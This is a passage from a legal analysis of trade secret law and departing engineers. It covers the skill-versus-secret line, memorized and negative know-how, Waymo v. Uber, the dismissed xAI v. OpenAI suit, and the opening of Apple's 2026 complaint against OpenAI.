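Under the Restatement, courts also ordinarily refuse to protect information so closely bound up with a worker's overall experience that protecting it would keep the worker from getting a job that matches his or her qualifications. This is probably the most important factor for specialists, and the hardest to apply. In a separate opinion agreeing with the result in *SI Handling*, Judge Adams noted that a worker's skill and the employer's competitive advantage are increasingly difficult to separate in high-technology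 industries. He worried that an employee who wants to obey the law may have no satisfactory way of telling which information is off limits.

### Secrets carried in memory

According to Murphy's *Can't Get It Out of My Head* (2023), the earliest trade secret cases allowed suits over secrets that someone had memorized in order to take them. But those courts did not distinguish deliberate memorization from simply remembering.

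Later courts have mostly rejected memory as a defense. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), the Washington Supreme Court held that former employees could be liable for using a confidential client list whether they had it on paper or had memorized it. Allowing the defense would reward people with good memories and leave short formulas, which are easy to memorize, with almost no protection.

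Yet courts also say that workers may take their memories with them. Higginbotham quoted an earlier Pennsylvania decision that entitles a departing employee to "the experience, knowledge, memory, and skill" gained on the job. This is compatible with protecting memorized secrets if the court looks at what the engineer remembers. The employer can protect a tolerance that the engineer remembers, but a lesson about how to approach a problem usually belongs to the engineer.

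Cases of honest forgetting are harder. An engineer might set a penalty to 0.3 because that value feels right, without recalling that it came from a confidential document at their last job. Murphy points out that the first Restatement, published in 1939, made liability depend on what the defendant knew. The modern statutes also cover someone who had reason to know, so forgetting is not a complete defense. An engineer who picks a common value faces little risk, but one who reproduces six unusual values in the right order will struggle to explain where they came from.

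### Can a secret belong to the worker?

Employers may share secrets with their staff, but they can no longer stop an employee from using a secret once it becomes part of the employee's general skill. Hrdy calls this a central paradox of trade secret law, and it raises the question of whether information can be secret and still belong to the worker.

Many courts in effect make no separate exception for an engineer's general skill. They check whether people outside the company know the information, or whether the employee knew it before taking the job. If neither is true, they treat it as the employer's. This approach is practical because both questions have factual answers and a company can predict what it will be able to protect. It also fits the wording of the Defend Trade Secrets Act, whose definition of a trade secret has no exception for skill.

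Hrdy thinks these courts misunderstand the rule. In her view, it originally let workers take the skills they improved on the job to a new employer, so it must cover some things they learned from the old employer that outsiders do not know. Her test is whether the employee needs the information to keep working in the profession. A court that asks only whether the information is generally known skips that question, and may keep someone who never signed a non-compete out of a new job.

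The older cases give her considerable support. *Wexler* assumed that the formulas were secret and let the chemist use them anyway. In *SI Handling*, the court accepted that the engineers' know-how was valuable and that SI had paid a high price for it, but refused to let SI own it. *Winston* is less clear, because Browning wrote that the general approach was both publicly known and part of the technicians' "intellectual equipment". If all such intellectual equipment were also publicly known, the skill rule would add nothing to the requirement of secrecy.

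The main objection to Hrdy's view is that it could give the least protection to employers with the most specialized staff. Only a few hundred people may know how to train the largest models, and nearly everything they know could be called necessary to their profession. A court could meet this objection by asking how specific the information is. An engineer needs to know how to choose a data mixture to keep working, but does not need the former employer's exact percentages. This test would not settle intermediate cases, such as an unpublished rule of thumb that works at every laboratory. Hrdy's reading explains the old cases better than the narrower one does, but a defendant who relies on it today should also be ready to prove that the information was generally known.

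### Knowledge of what fails

Much of what an experienced engineer knows is negative know-how, which is knowledge of what doesn't work. It saves the next employer the money of repeating failed experiments, and it is nearly impossible to forget.

The trial judge in *Winston* had barred the former Mincom employees from using their knowledge of "what not to do" and of the reasons for the machine's specifications. Browning struck out both bans. He reasoned that the employees could not avoid using this knowledge in any new work on the same general approach, so the only way to enforce the bans would be to keep them out of the field. He did not decide whether such knowledge can ever be a trade secret. Higginbotham went further and thought it "doubtful" that Pennsylvania law let an employer keep its employees' knowledge of past failures as a secret.

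The official comment to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model law on which California based CUTSA, supports employers who claim failed research as a trade secret. Under the comment, trade secrets can include information that is valuable "from a negative viewpoint", such as the results of long and expensive research proving that a certain process will not work. An employer with a written record of such research therefore has a reasonable claim, especially if the engineer copied the record.

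Pedraza-Farina (2017) argues in *Spill Your (Trade) Secrets* that courts should not protect technical negative know-how (knowledge of what does not work) in industries where technology moves fast, many companies each hold part of the relevant knowledge, and local engineers habitually share it openly. She expects weaker protection there to lead to more sharing rather than more elaborate secrecy. AI development fits the first two conditions well, but the third is less certain now that leading laboratories publish much less about how they train their models.

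Employers also find it harder to prove use of negative know-how than use of a positive secret. Using a positive secret leaves traces in the new product, such as a matching number, but using negative know-how means not trying something, and a competitor can usually give several innocent reasons for that.

### *Waymo v. Uber*

All of these problems came up in the suit over Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer in Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo. The dispute was about LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams so that a car can detect its surroundings. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the evidence in a May 11, 2017 order in *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc.*

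In the summer of 2015, Levandowski told a colleague that Uber would be interested in buying Waymo's LiDAR team. On December 11 he installed special software on his work laptop and downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files (9.7 gigabytes). Three days later he attached a portable storage device to the laptop for about eight hours, and on December 18 he wiped the laptop. In January he told the same colleague that he planned to "replicate" Waymo's LiDAR at a new company. He resigned without notice on January 27, 2016. That August, Uber bought his company Otto for about $680 million and put him in charge of its self-driving cars.

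Waymo discovered the downloads around October. In December a supplier accidentally emailed a Waymo employee drawings of an Uber circuit board that Waymo thought closely resembled its own. Waymo sued Uber and Otto in February 2017, but not Levandowski, whose employment agreements contained an arbitration clause. He invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself and answered almost no questions. Uber replied that its searches had found none of the files on its servers and that it had developed its LiDAR independently.

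#### General engineering principles

Waymo listed 121 trade secrets. Judge Alsup found that it had repeatedly claimed a broad range of solutions to an engineering problem when it had worked out only one. One claim concerned the position of laser diodes on a circuit board. A diode can overhang the board's edge, stop short of it or sit flush with it, and engineers already knew the advantages of each, so Waymo could not own a whole category of positions. When Alsup pressed the point, Waymo narrowed its claim to one specific design value, which the public version of the order blacks out. Alsup thought that value would probably qualify as a secret. Uber used the same value, and Alsup did not believe an Uber engineer's explanation that the number "was easy to type".

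Another claim covered any LiDAR circuit board with a certain kind of spacing between its light sources. Alsup explained why the idea followed from elementary optics. If a column of evenly spaced lasers shines through a lens onto a road, the points of light land farther apart with distance, so the sensor collects too little information about distant objects. A designer who wants better coverage has to adjust the spacing. Alsup called this "nothing more than Optics 101" and, citing *Winston*, held that general engineering principles belong to technical employees.

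#### The May 2017 injunction

Alsup concluded that Uber had known, or should have known, that Levandowski had the files, and that Waymo had raised serious questions about whether Uber was using some of their contents. He still refused to stop Uber from using any of the 121 claimed secrets, including the two for which Waymo's evidence was strongest. Waymo had claimed too much and kept changing its definitions, and a ban on all 121 would in effect have halted Uber's program. He directed the order mainly at Levandowski and the files:

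- Uber had to remove Levandowski from all LiDAR work and do everything in its power to keep him from discussing the subject with its staff, suppliers or customers.
- It had to use its full authority as an employer to stop anyone from using the files and to have them returned by May 31.
- By June 23 it had to account under oath for everyone who had seen or heard any part of the files. It also had to log every conversation in which Levandowski had mentioned LiDAR to its staff, suppliers or consultants.
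- Waymo's lawyers and one expert could inspect all of Uber's ongoing LiDAR work, and Waymo could question seven more witnesses on short notice.
- A special master, a person whom the court appoints to supervise compliance, could visit Uber's offices and monitor communications.

The order took effect once Waymo posted $5 million as security. It did not require Uber to fire Levandowski, but Uber fired him at the end of May. His removal from LiDAR work resembles a remedy under the inevitable disclosure doctrine, but Alsup based it on evidence that Levandowski had taken files and still had them. Alsup reasoned that if Levandowski consulted the files at home, Uber could present the result as his own brilliance and nobody could trace it to the files.

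#### From 121 secrets to eight

Alsup required Waymo to shorten its list before trial, and Waymo chose nine secrets. On October 30, 2017, he ruled on two of them in a second order, also titled *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2017). He threw out number 96, which claimed the complete plans of one circuit board, with hundreds of components, along with any strategies "reflected" in them. Uber would have had to prove that each part was either not secret or not in its product. The feature Waymo eventually identified was close to the claim that Alsup had already rejected as basic optics, and Uber's version was different.

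Waymo's alleged trade secret number nine was a particular use of lenses. Uber argued that it was a basic optical concept, citing one of Waymo's patents and another company's LiDAR. Neither showed the whole design, and Waymo's engineers testified that this use of lenses was not generally known. Judge Alsup let the jury decide whether the claim covered only the "ordinary concepts and skills inherent in the head of every LiDAR engineer". An engineer accused of taking a secret may therefore not learn until trial whether it was part of their general skill.

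The order also shows a weakness in Waymo's account of the downloads. A Waymo engineer had told the company's lawyers that the files were "low-value" and that engineers regularly downloaded the entire repository. Waymo disclosed this only under court order. The engineer's statements don't explain why Levandowski wiped his laptop, but they do show why the number of files is a poor measure of how many secrets an engineer took.

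Neither order decided whether Waymo could claim negative know-how. Alsup was skeptical of the idea in court before the trial, asking whether an engineer was supposed to get a lobotomy before going to the next job. His remark is close to Browning's reasoning in *Winston*, though it was not a ruling.

#### The settlement and the criminal case

The trial began on February 5, 2018, with eight alleged trade secrets left. The companies settled on its fifth day, before the jury could decide whether the one numbered nine was a secret or ordinary skill. Uber gave Waymo shares then worth about $245 million and agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information in its self-driving technology. Uber's chief executive expressed regret but said he did not believe any trade secrets had reached the company.

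In May 2017 Alsup had also referred the matter to federal prosecutors on his own initiative, which CDF Labor Law (2017) called a rare move. Prosecutors charged Levandowski in August 2019 with 33 counts of theft or attempted theft of trade secrets. He pleaded guilty in March 2020 to one count, over an internal document that tracked the project's progress. Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served any of it. Because of the plea, the criminal case also did not decide where Levandowski's skill ended and Waymo's secrets began.

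### Sorting what a training engineer knows

The table sorts eight things that a hypothetical engineer knows, by analogy with the cases above. The engineer trained language models at one California company, signed a standard confidentiality agreement and now works for a competitor. No court has ruled on this list.

| What the engineer knows | Probable result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| How a published model architecture works | Clearly free to use | Anyone can read the paper |
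| How to tell from a graph that a training run is going wrong | Clearly free to use | This is an ability gained through experience |
| The exact data mixture of an unreleased model | Clearly the old employer's | It is specific and unpublished, even if the engineer only remembers it |
| The contents of a copied log of 200 failed experiments | Clearly the old employer's, apart from published results | It is a compiled record, and the engineer took a document |
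| A general memory that one approach failed | Contested | Negative know-how |
| That an unpublished method works on very large models | Contested | It is valuable but very general |
| An unpublished technique that the engineer invented at the old job | Contested, but usually the old employer's | The agreement normally covers it |
| Which supplier sells good training data, and at what price | Contested, but usually free to use | The supplier can normally tell other customers |

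Knowledge of what failed at a former employer is the kind of information most likely to come up in daily work. If a new colleague proposes an approach that failed there, the engineer can hardly pretend to have no opinion. Saying "I don't think that will work" is probably safe, because any experienced person might offer that judgment. It is riskier to repeat the old company's test results, or to explain that the method broke down at a certain model size and why. Engineers also have to describe their experience to find work, and the judge in *xAI v. OpenAI* treated interview questions about past work as routine.

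Knowing that a method works may be worth more than knowing that one fails, because a competitor then knows where to spend its computing budget. The former Mincom employees in *Winston* had similar knowledge. They knew how accurate the new recorder was before the public did, and Mincom accused them of using that knowledge to win over investors. The trial judge held that this knowledge was not a trade secret. Browning thought the question might be close for some of the information, but did not need to decide it. An AI company would have a stronger claim if it could describe the method in detail and show that competitors were still unsure whether to try it.

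The technique the engineer invented would belong to the engineer under *Wexler*, where there was no contract. If the engineer signed an agreement, the employer has the stronger claim under *Winston*, but the engineer may still use the skill that led to the invention and look for a different solution to the same problem. Under *SI Handling*, the supplier's identity is not protected unless the supplier has promised to keep the relationship confidential or built the data set to the old employer's secret specifications.

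### The European Union and England

The European Union's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive includes a version of the skill rule. Under Article 1(3), the directive gives no ground for restricting employees' mobility or, in particular, for limiting their use of "experience and skills honestly acquired in the normal course of their employment". Unlike the American statutes, the directive treats skill separately from information that is not a trade secret, which fits Hrdy's view that the two questions differ. It does not define skill, so national courts still have to decide what counts. An employer could argue from the word "honestly" that an engineer who memorized a formula in order to take it cannot call it experience.

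English courts had reached a similar position in *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986). Fowler had been the sales manager of a company that sold fresh chickens from refrigerated vans. He started a competing van business, hired several of his former colleagues and used what they knew about customers, routes, delivery times and prices. The Court of Appeal held that employees owe a broad duty of loyalty while they work for a company, but after they leave they need only protect trade secrets and information confidential enough to deserve the same treatment, unless a contract goes further. The sales information did not meet that standard, and the company lost.

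The court considered the nature of the job and of the information, whether the employer had stressed that the information was confidential, and whether the employee could easily separate it from other information that he was free to use. An AI engineer could easily separate out a table of hyperparameters, but not a sense of which experiments are worth running. England also lets employers enforce reasonable non-compete clauses, which gives an English company another way to protect what its engineers know. A Californian company doesn't have that option, so its protection depends more on how California's courts define skill.

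## When the new employer is liable for what a recruit took

An old employer that can prove an engineer took its secret has a claim against the engineer. To reach the new employer, it must also connect the company to the wrong. There are three ways to do that, and each requires different facts:

- Direct misappropriation: the company itself acquired, disclosed or used the secret, and knew or had reason to know of the wrong. The complaint must describe what reached the company and why its staff should have recognized it as someone else's secret.
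- Inducement: the company told or encouraged a recruit to take or disclose the secret. The complaint needs facts about the company's own conduct, such as a recruiter's request for files or a job offer that depended on them.
- Vicarious liability: the company answers for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their work. The complaint must show that the recruit used the secret after starting the new job, and at least partly for the new employer's benefit. The company can be liable even if it had forbidden such use.

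The plaintiff must put these facts in its complaint before it sees any of the defendant's files. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the Supreme Court held that judges must accept a complaint's factual allegations but may disregard bare conclusions. The facts alleged must make wrongdoing plausible, not just possible. Plaintiffs often plead "on information and belief", meaning they believe something they cannot yet prove, but they must still allege facts that make the belief plausible.

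OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) contrasts two cases from the federal court in San Francisco on when a new employer is vicariously liable. In *Alert Enterprise v. Rana* (2023), the plaintiff alleged that an employee had met repeatedly with a competitor's chief executive, downloaded thousands of files, erased the evidence and joined the competitor without returning anything. The competitor refused to confirm that it had screened him. The court still dismissed the claim against the competitor because the plaintiff alleged no facts suggesting that he used the files in his new job. In *Flexport v. Freightmate AI* (2025), Judge Rita Lin let a similar claim proceed. Flexport had alleged that its former employee retained its trade secrets, that the new company launched competing products at "incredible" speed, and that one product had functions similar to those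 of the allegedly stolen source code.

### Eight departures from xAI

Judge Lin also heard *xAI v. OpenAI*. In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. That August, xAI sued one of them, Xuechen Li, a senior engineer who had worked on training its Grok 4 model. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accused him of breaching his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets and unlawfully accessing computer data, among other things. Konduparty (2026) reports that Li has denied wrongdoing in that case.

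On September 24, xAI filed a separate suit against OpenAI alone. It alleged that OpenAI had hired at least eight xAI employees in a "hiring spree" meant to obtain proprietary information, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025). xAI also alleged that OpenAI had used large pay packages to entice Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, to steal source code as they left.

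The allegations about Li were the most detailed. xAI alleged that he revealed confidential information in an interview presentation on July 13, 2025. On July 24 an OpenAI recruiter told him over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, that she was sending a link, which xAI believed led to a cloud storage location. The next day he allegedly uploaded xAI's source code to a personal cloud account and later moved it to his own laptop. Around the time of one of his downloads, the recruiter replied "nw!" to a message from him whose contents are unknown. xAI read this as "no way!" and OpenAI read it as "no worries", according to Belanger (2026), in *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules*.

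OpenAI's motion describes xAI's chronology in two ways. In one passage, Li accepts the job and then downloads the code, while in another, OpenAI offers him the job only after the theft. The second sequence is worse for OpenAI because an offer made after a theft looks more like payment for it.

Fraiture allegedly copied source code from his xAI laptop to a personal device one day after accepting OpenAI's offer and about a month before he started there. xAI also accused him of taking a recording in which Musk discussed the company's plans, product roadmap and commercial contracts. But its original complaint alleged that he deleted the code while on garden leave, a paid notice period during which a departing employee does not work, before he joined OpenAI on September 2.

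The third person was a senior finance executive whom xAI did not name. xAI alleged that he left as part of a "corrupt bargain" to exploit xAI's information at OpenAI, where he took a job focused on data centers. As evidence, xAI cited his refusal to sign a certificate when he left, a profane email, and his remark about the company's "secret sauce". xAI said he meant its data center operations. OpenAI replied that he meant the people on the data center team.

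xAI had less to say about the other five. Two kept xAI work chats on their personal devices and later shared information from them with an unidentified third party, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026). Another tried to open an internal xAI document about data center optimization after starting at OpenAI, but failed. xAI did not allege that the last two took anything.

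### OpenAI's motion and answer

OpenAI responded on October 2, 2025 with a motion to dismiss and an answer that disputed the facts.

In its motion, OpenAI repeatedly pointed to what xAI had not alleged. xAI alleged that Li put the source code in his own cloud account, but not that he sent it to the location OpenAI had linked to. It alleged that Fraiture copied the code, but not that he still had it when he started work at OpenAI. OpenAI also argued that recruiters are supposed to talk to candidates, and that high pay proves little in a market where xAI itself had offered both engineers millions of dollars. It cited *Arthur J. Gallagher & Co. v. Tarantino* (2020), in which the court refused to infer from a competitor's pay structure that the competitor had directed new hires to take secrets.

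According to OpenAI, xAI would have to allege that the two engineers' pay exceeded what they were worth without stolen secrets. Few plaintiffs could meet that test, since no outsider knows what a particular researcher is worth to a particular laboratory. A weaker version of the argument is convincing, though. A company would be expected to make a large offer whether or not it wanted stolen files, so the offer is little evidence either way.

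In its answer, OpenAI (2025) reproduced the recruiter's emails to Li. It said that the link led to a standard recruiting portal with documents about pay and benefits, and that Li could not upload or download files there. According to OpenAI, he never gave the company any source code or told it that he had taken some. OpenAI also said that it requires new employees to agree not to bring in or use a former employer's confidential information.

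OpenAI said the finance executive had no contact with it until several weeks after he left xAI, and that he quit because he refused to tolerate unlawful activity there, an accusation he had made in an arbitration claim. It explained the work chats on personal devices by saying that xAI had employees use personal messaging apps for work and sometimes kept sending information to people who had left. The case ended before anyone could test these statements against evidence.

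### The dismissal of February 2026

xAI amended its complaint that October, before Judge Lin had ruled on the motion, so OpenAI had to file a new one. Among the exhibits was the TRO that xAI had already won against Li. Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* called it particularly significant, because the court had found that xAI was likely to succeed against Li, and argued that this strengthened the claim against OpenAI for the same conduct.

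On January 30, 2026, Judge Lin set out her provisional reasoning, employee by employee, in *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). At the hearing on February 3, xAI's lawyers urged her to consider the "whole gestalt" of the allegations instead, according to *XAI Fights Uphill To Keep Alive OpenAI IP Theft Suit* (Atkins, 2026). On February 24 she dismissed the complaint but gave xAI until March 17 to amend it. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (Daily Journal, 2026).

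On inducement, the judge accepted that several employees had taken information at about the same time, and that two of them were messaging the same recruiter on an encrypted app as they did it. But xAI had offered no facts suggesting that OpenAI told or encouraged them to take it. She had found the "nw!" message insufficient in her January notice because nobody knew what Li had written to prompt it.

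The theory of direct misappropriation failed because the complaint alleged no facts from which to infer that OpenAI itself had acquired or used xAI's secrets. Even if Li had disclosed any of them in an interview, xAI still had to show why OpenAI would have known what they were.

Vicarious liability required that the employees use the trade secrets on the job. The judge found the claim insufficient, for reasons that differed from person to person. Li never worked for OpenAI. The finance executive could have had many reasons to be hostile to xAI as he left. The work chats might not have contained trade secrets, and xAI had not plausibly alleged that the two employees shared them as part of their work for OpenAI. The attempt to open the data center document had failed.

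The allegations about Fraiture came closest to supporting a claim against OpenAI, since he had allegedly taken source code and then started a similar job there. Judge Lin reasoned in January that if this were enough, a company would face liability whenever a recruit had secretly taken files when leaving their old job, even if nobody used them. She wrote that this would be "a hair's breadth away" from liability for mere possession. She also rejected xAI's claim under California's unfair competition law, which rested on the same facts as the trade secret claim.

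According to Courthouse News Service's account of the ruling, xAI had sued the wrong party. Judge Lin thought xAI might have valid claims against "a couple" of its former employees, but OpenAI was the only defendant.

### How the order against Li weakened the later claim

The TRO barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he had deleted its confidential information, and OpenAI then withdrew his job offer. Tishler points out that xAI's early success removed one way to hold OpenAI liable. A company is vicariously liable for what its employees do at work, but Li never started working at OpenAI. xAI also couldn't argue that OpenAI had benefited from what he knew by putting him on a project.

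Tishler thinks xAI probably needed the order anyway, and the order may have hurt xAI less than it seems. It was meant to prevent harm that xAI would otherwise have had to seek compensation for. Even if Li had started work, xAI would still have needed facts showing that he used its code, and it had no such facts about Fraiture, who did start.

### The refusal of a stay

xAI had three weeks to fix its complaint but asked Judge Lin to pause the case for six months, hoping to add evidence from discovery in other litigation. OpenAI called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). Judge Lin refused on March 9 because a plaintiff has to finish investigating its claims before it sues.

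### Li's presentation and the dismissal of June 2026

xAI's next complaint dropped the unfair competition claim and concentrated on the interview presentation that OpenAI said had never taken place. xAI alleged that OpenAI wanted secrets related to the July 2025 release of Grok 4, as ARY News' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* reported. Judge Lin dismissed this complaint on June 15, without leave to amend, and explained why in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*.

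#### Inducement

xAI alleged that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training and recruited Li because he was responsible for both on Grok 4. Its head of research discussed that work with him, and it arranged for him to meet the leaders of its own teams in those areas. OpenAI usually asks candidates to present a past project, and for engineers the presentation typically covers technical aspects. In xAI's view, asking Li for one amounted to asking for its methods.

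Judge Lin held that asking candidates about previous work is a routine part of hiring and does not by itself induce them to disclose secrets. An engineer can give a technical talk without revealing secrets. She acknowledged xAI's distinction between asking about experience and asking for a competitor's "proprietary methods", but found no facts suggesting that OpenAI had asked for such methods.

xAI also argued that OpenAI encouraged Li by continuing to recruit him after he had revealed its secrets. The judge thought that continued interest could potentially show inducement, but only if OpenAI knew or should have known that he had disclosed trade secrets.

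#### Knowledge

xAI therefore tried to show what OpenAI's interviewers must have understood. It described a slide deck with "confidential material" on its first page. Later slides allegedly covered training recipes, checkpoints (saved versions of a model from partway through training), problems found in Grok's training, and which methods had worked best. The interviewers specialized in the same field and had probably signed confidentiality agreements of their own. An xAI engineer had confirmed that the deck disclosed several of the company's trade secrets.

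Judge Lin found this too vague. xAI did not allege that Li had shown the slides, only that he had used them in some way, and it did not say how much detail they contained. An xAI engineer could recognize xAI's secrets in them, but that did not mean an OpenAI engineer would.

Relying on the "confidential" label required three further inferences, and she found an innocent explanation at each step. Li might have used the slides as private notes, so the interviewers might never have seen or heard the label. If they noticed it, they could have taken it to refer to his agreement with OpenAI to keep the recruitment confidential. Even if they understood that the information was confidential to xAI, they might have thought it was merely sensitive, which is not enough to make something a trade secret. She contrasted this with *Genentech v. JHL Biotech* (2019), in which the defendant allegedly received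 a technical report with Genentech's name and "CONFIDENTIAL" in its title, along with a warning not to show it to others.

Judge Lin set a demanding standard in this part of the ruling by requiring facts that tended to exclude the innocent explanations, even though reinforcement learning specialists who hear a rival's engineer describe which training recipes worked have some reason to suspect that they are hearing secrets. But xAI weakened its own case by not filing the slide deck. It evidently had the deck, since one of its engineers had assessed it, and it could have asked to file a copy under seal. Without the slides, the judge could not tell whether they contained settings and results or only headings that any specialist might have written.

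xAI had one more argument. In a separate case, Li had invoked his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself when asked whether he had shared xAI's secrets with OpenAI. Civil courts may draw an adverse inference from such a refusal. Judge Lin answered that this could at most suggest that Li shared secrets, and would not show that OpenAI recognized them.

#### Passive receipt

Judge Lin gave a second reason for rejecting the claim that Li had disclosed secrets to OpenAI. Even if OpenAI had known it was hearing trade secrets, xAI alleged only that OpenAI had received them. Receiving a secret is not disclosing or using it, so the claim depended on whether OpenAI had "acquired" the secrets. She held that acquisition under the DTSA requires active conduct, relying partly on the California appeal court's decision in *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel* (2010).

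Silvaco, which made software for designing electronic circuits, accused another software company of using stolen Silvaco source code to build a product. It then sued Intel, which had bought that product. Intel had only the machine-readable program, which did not reveal the source code. The court held that running the program was not a use of the secret, much as someone who eats a pie does not use the recipe. It also held that a person does not ordinarily "acquire" something by accident, because the word implies acting to get it.

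That reasoning fits Intel better than OpenAI. Intel bought a finished product and never saw the secret, while OpenAI allegedly asked Li for a technical presentation and sent specialists to hear it. If the interviewers knew he was revealing secrets and kept asking questions, it would be odd to call them passive. xAI cited *JustMed v. Byce* (2010), a Ninth Circuit decision under Idaho's trade secret law that relied on a dictionary definition of "acquire" as coming into possession or control of something. Judge Lin replied that this definition did not address the difference between active and passive conduct. A broader reading of "acquire" would still not make companies liable for every careless remark in an interview, because the plaintiff would also have to prove knowledge.

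### The appeal

xAI gave notice of an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported on July 13. The June order therefore ended the case only in Judge Lin's court. To revive it, xAI has to overcome both of her reasons on disclosure, or persuade the appeal judges that she was wrong about inducement.

On the same day, OpenAI asked Judge Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million in legal fees. It argued that xAI had sued in bad faith to discourage employees from joining a rival, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026). The DTSA allows such an award if a plaintiff brings a claim in bad faith. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (2026) describes this as a considerably higher bar than losing twice before the same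 judge.

### *Apple v. Rivos*

Apple had faced much the same difficulty in an earlier suit against Rivos, a chip design startup. Apple sued in 2022, after Rivos had hired dozens of its engineers, and alleged that some of them had taken confidential files about Apple's processors. In August 2023 Judge Edward Davila dismissed the trade secret claim against Rivos but let Apple amend it. OpenAI quotes his reasoning in its motion: an engineer's "mere possession" of Apple's information did not support an inference that the engineer had disclosed or used it at Rivos.

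But Apple had also sued the engineers, and its contract claims against them survived, so the lawsuit continued while Apple tried to repair its case against Rivos. In early 2024 the companies settled, with Rivos agreeing to a forensic examination of its systems and the removal of any Apple information found there.

Apple thus obtained internal information from its rival without having proved anything against it. xAI kept its claims against Li in a separate suit and never added Fraiture to its suit against OpenAI, so when its theory about OpenAI failed, that suit had no claims left. A plaintiff with strong evidence against an engineer and weak evidence against the employer has good reason to sue them together, although the employer can still ask the court to dismiss the claims against it.

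### Whether the rule asks too much of plaintiffs

The main argument for Judge Lin's approach is that hiring from a competitor is different from stealing its secrets, as Tishler told Ars Technica (Beck Reed Riden, *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*). Almost every experienced AI engineer has worked with somebody's confidential information. OpenAI noted that xAI's founders had come from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. If a similar role and a suspicious download were enough to bring a claim against the new employer, companies might avoid hiring from rivals, and engineers would lose much of the mobility that California protects by banning non-competes.

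xAI's answer is that it did not sue over hiring alone. It alleged that two engineers copied source code while in contact with the same recruiter, and it is fair to ask whether that was coincidence. But engineers often copy files for their own reasons when they leave, and they are most likely to do so when they have another job lined up. The timing is therefore what one would expect with or without encouragement from the recruiter. A message asking for the code, or an interviewer's follow-up question about an unpublished setting, would have distinguished the two explanations.

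The best argument against the rule is that the new employer usually holds such messages and questions. xAI's lawyers told Judge Lin that they could not have evidence of encouragement before discovery, but she was asking for that evidence before she would allow it. The problem is worse in AI than in many industries, because an outsider can seldom tell what code or methods went into a model. The rule shields innocent employers from speculative suits, but it also makes it harder to sue a guilty employer that uses disappearing messages and keeps the results inside its data centers.

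Flexport got past a motion to dismiss before the same judge without having seen its competitor's files, by pointing to a competing product and how quickly it was developed. A plaintiff can also sue the engineer first. It can then examine the engineer's old work laptop, question the engineer under oath, and subpoena documents from the new employer. The DTSA gives it three years to sue from when it discovers the misappropriation or should have discovered it. xAI sued OpenAI about a month after suing Li, and could have waited for evidence from the first case.

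But waiting is risky. An engineer may refuse to testify, as Li did, and the new employer may delete messages or build on the secret in the meantime. The six-month pause that xAI requested would have reduced those risks and done little harm to OpenAI, beyond leaving it and its staff under accusation. Judge Lin's refusal is easier to defend as a way to deter future plaintiffs from suing first and looking for evidence afterwards than as a response to xAI's situation in March 2026.

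A plaintiff can also strengthen its case that the new employer knew about the taken information by writing to the employer before suing and identifying what the engineer took. OpenAI claims that its lawyers repeatedly asked xAI for these details before the suit and got no response. A specific reply would not have proved inducement, but it would have put OpenAI on notice within Fraiture's first few weeks in his new job.

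## How Apple framed its complaint against OpenAI, and how OpenAI answered

Apple sued OpenAI on July 10, 2026, less than four weeks after Judge Lin dismissed xAI's case for good. Apple could allege far more about OpenAI's own conduct than xAI could, largely because employees who were moving to OpenAI had left messages about their interviews and departures on Apple laptops. Many of those messages appear in Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026). OpenAI denies taking any Apple trade secrets, and no court has decided whose account of the facts is right.

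### Whom Apple sued

Apple named two of its former employees as defendants. Chang Liu worked on iPhone electronics for eight years and left for OpenAI in January 2026. Tang Tan spent 24 years at Apple, ending as vice president of product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch. In 2024 he and other former Apple executives founded io Products to develop hardware for OpenAI. OpenAI bought io in 2025 for about $6.5 billion and made Tan its chief hardware officer. The other defendants are io, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the public benefit corporation OpenAI Group.

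Unlike xAI's suit against OpenAI alone, Apple's could continue against Liu and Tan even if the court dismissed the companies.

Apple also calls io an alter ego of OpenAI. The law normally treats a company and its owner as separate, so neither is liable for the other's wrongs. A California court can disregard that separation if the two have such a unity of interest and ownership that they are not really separate, and if respecting it would be unjust. On the first point, Apple alleges that io and OpenAI share an address and that io's chief executive has worked for OpenAI since 2023. It also alleges, on information and belief, that OpenAI controlled io's hiring, interviews and choice of suppliers. On the second point, Apple argues that io could otherwise set up another shell company and keep using the secrets.

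Apple raises this theory to explain why the court has jurisdiction over io, but it hardly needs the theory for that, because io has its main office in San Francisco. The theory could matter more for liability. Apple gives no dates for what it says io did with a supplier. If those events came before the 2025 purchase, OpenAI might reply that a separate startup was responsible. Apple's factual support for that period is weak, since a shared address in 2026 is little evidence of who ran io in 2024. The argument about a new shell company is also weak, because a federal injunction already binds people who knowingly help a defendant evade it.

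### Four federal claims and none under CUTSA

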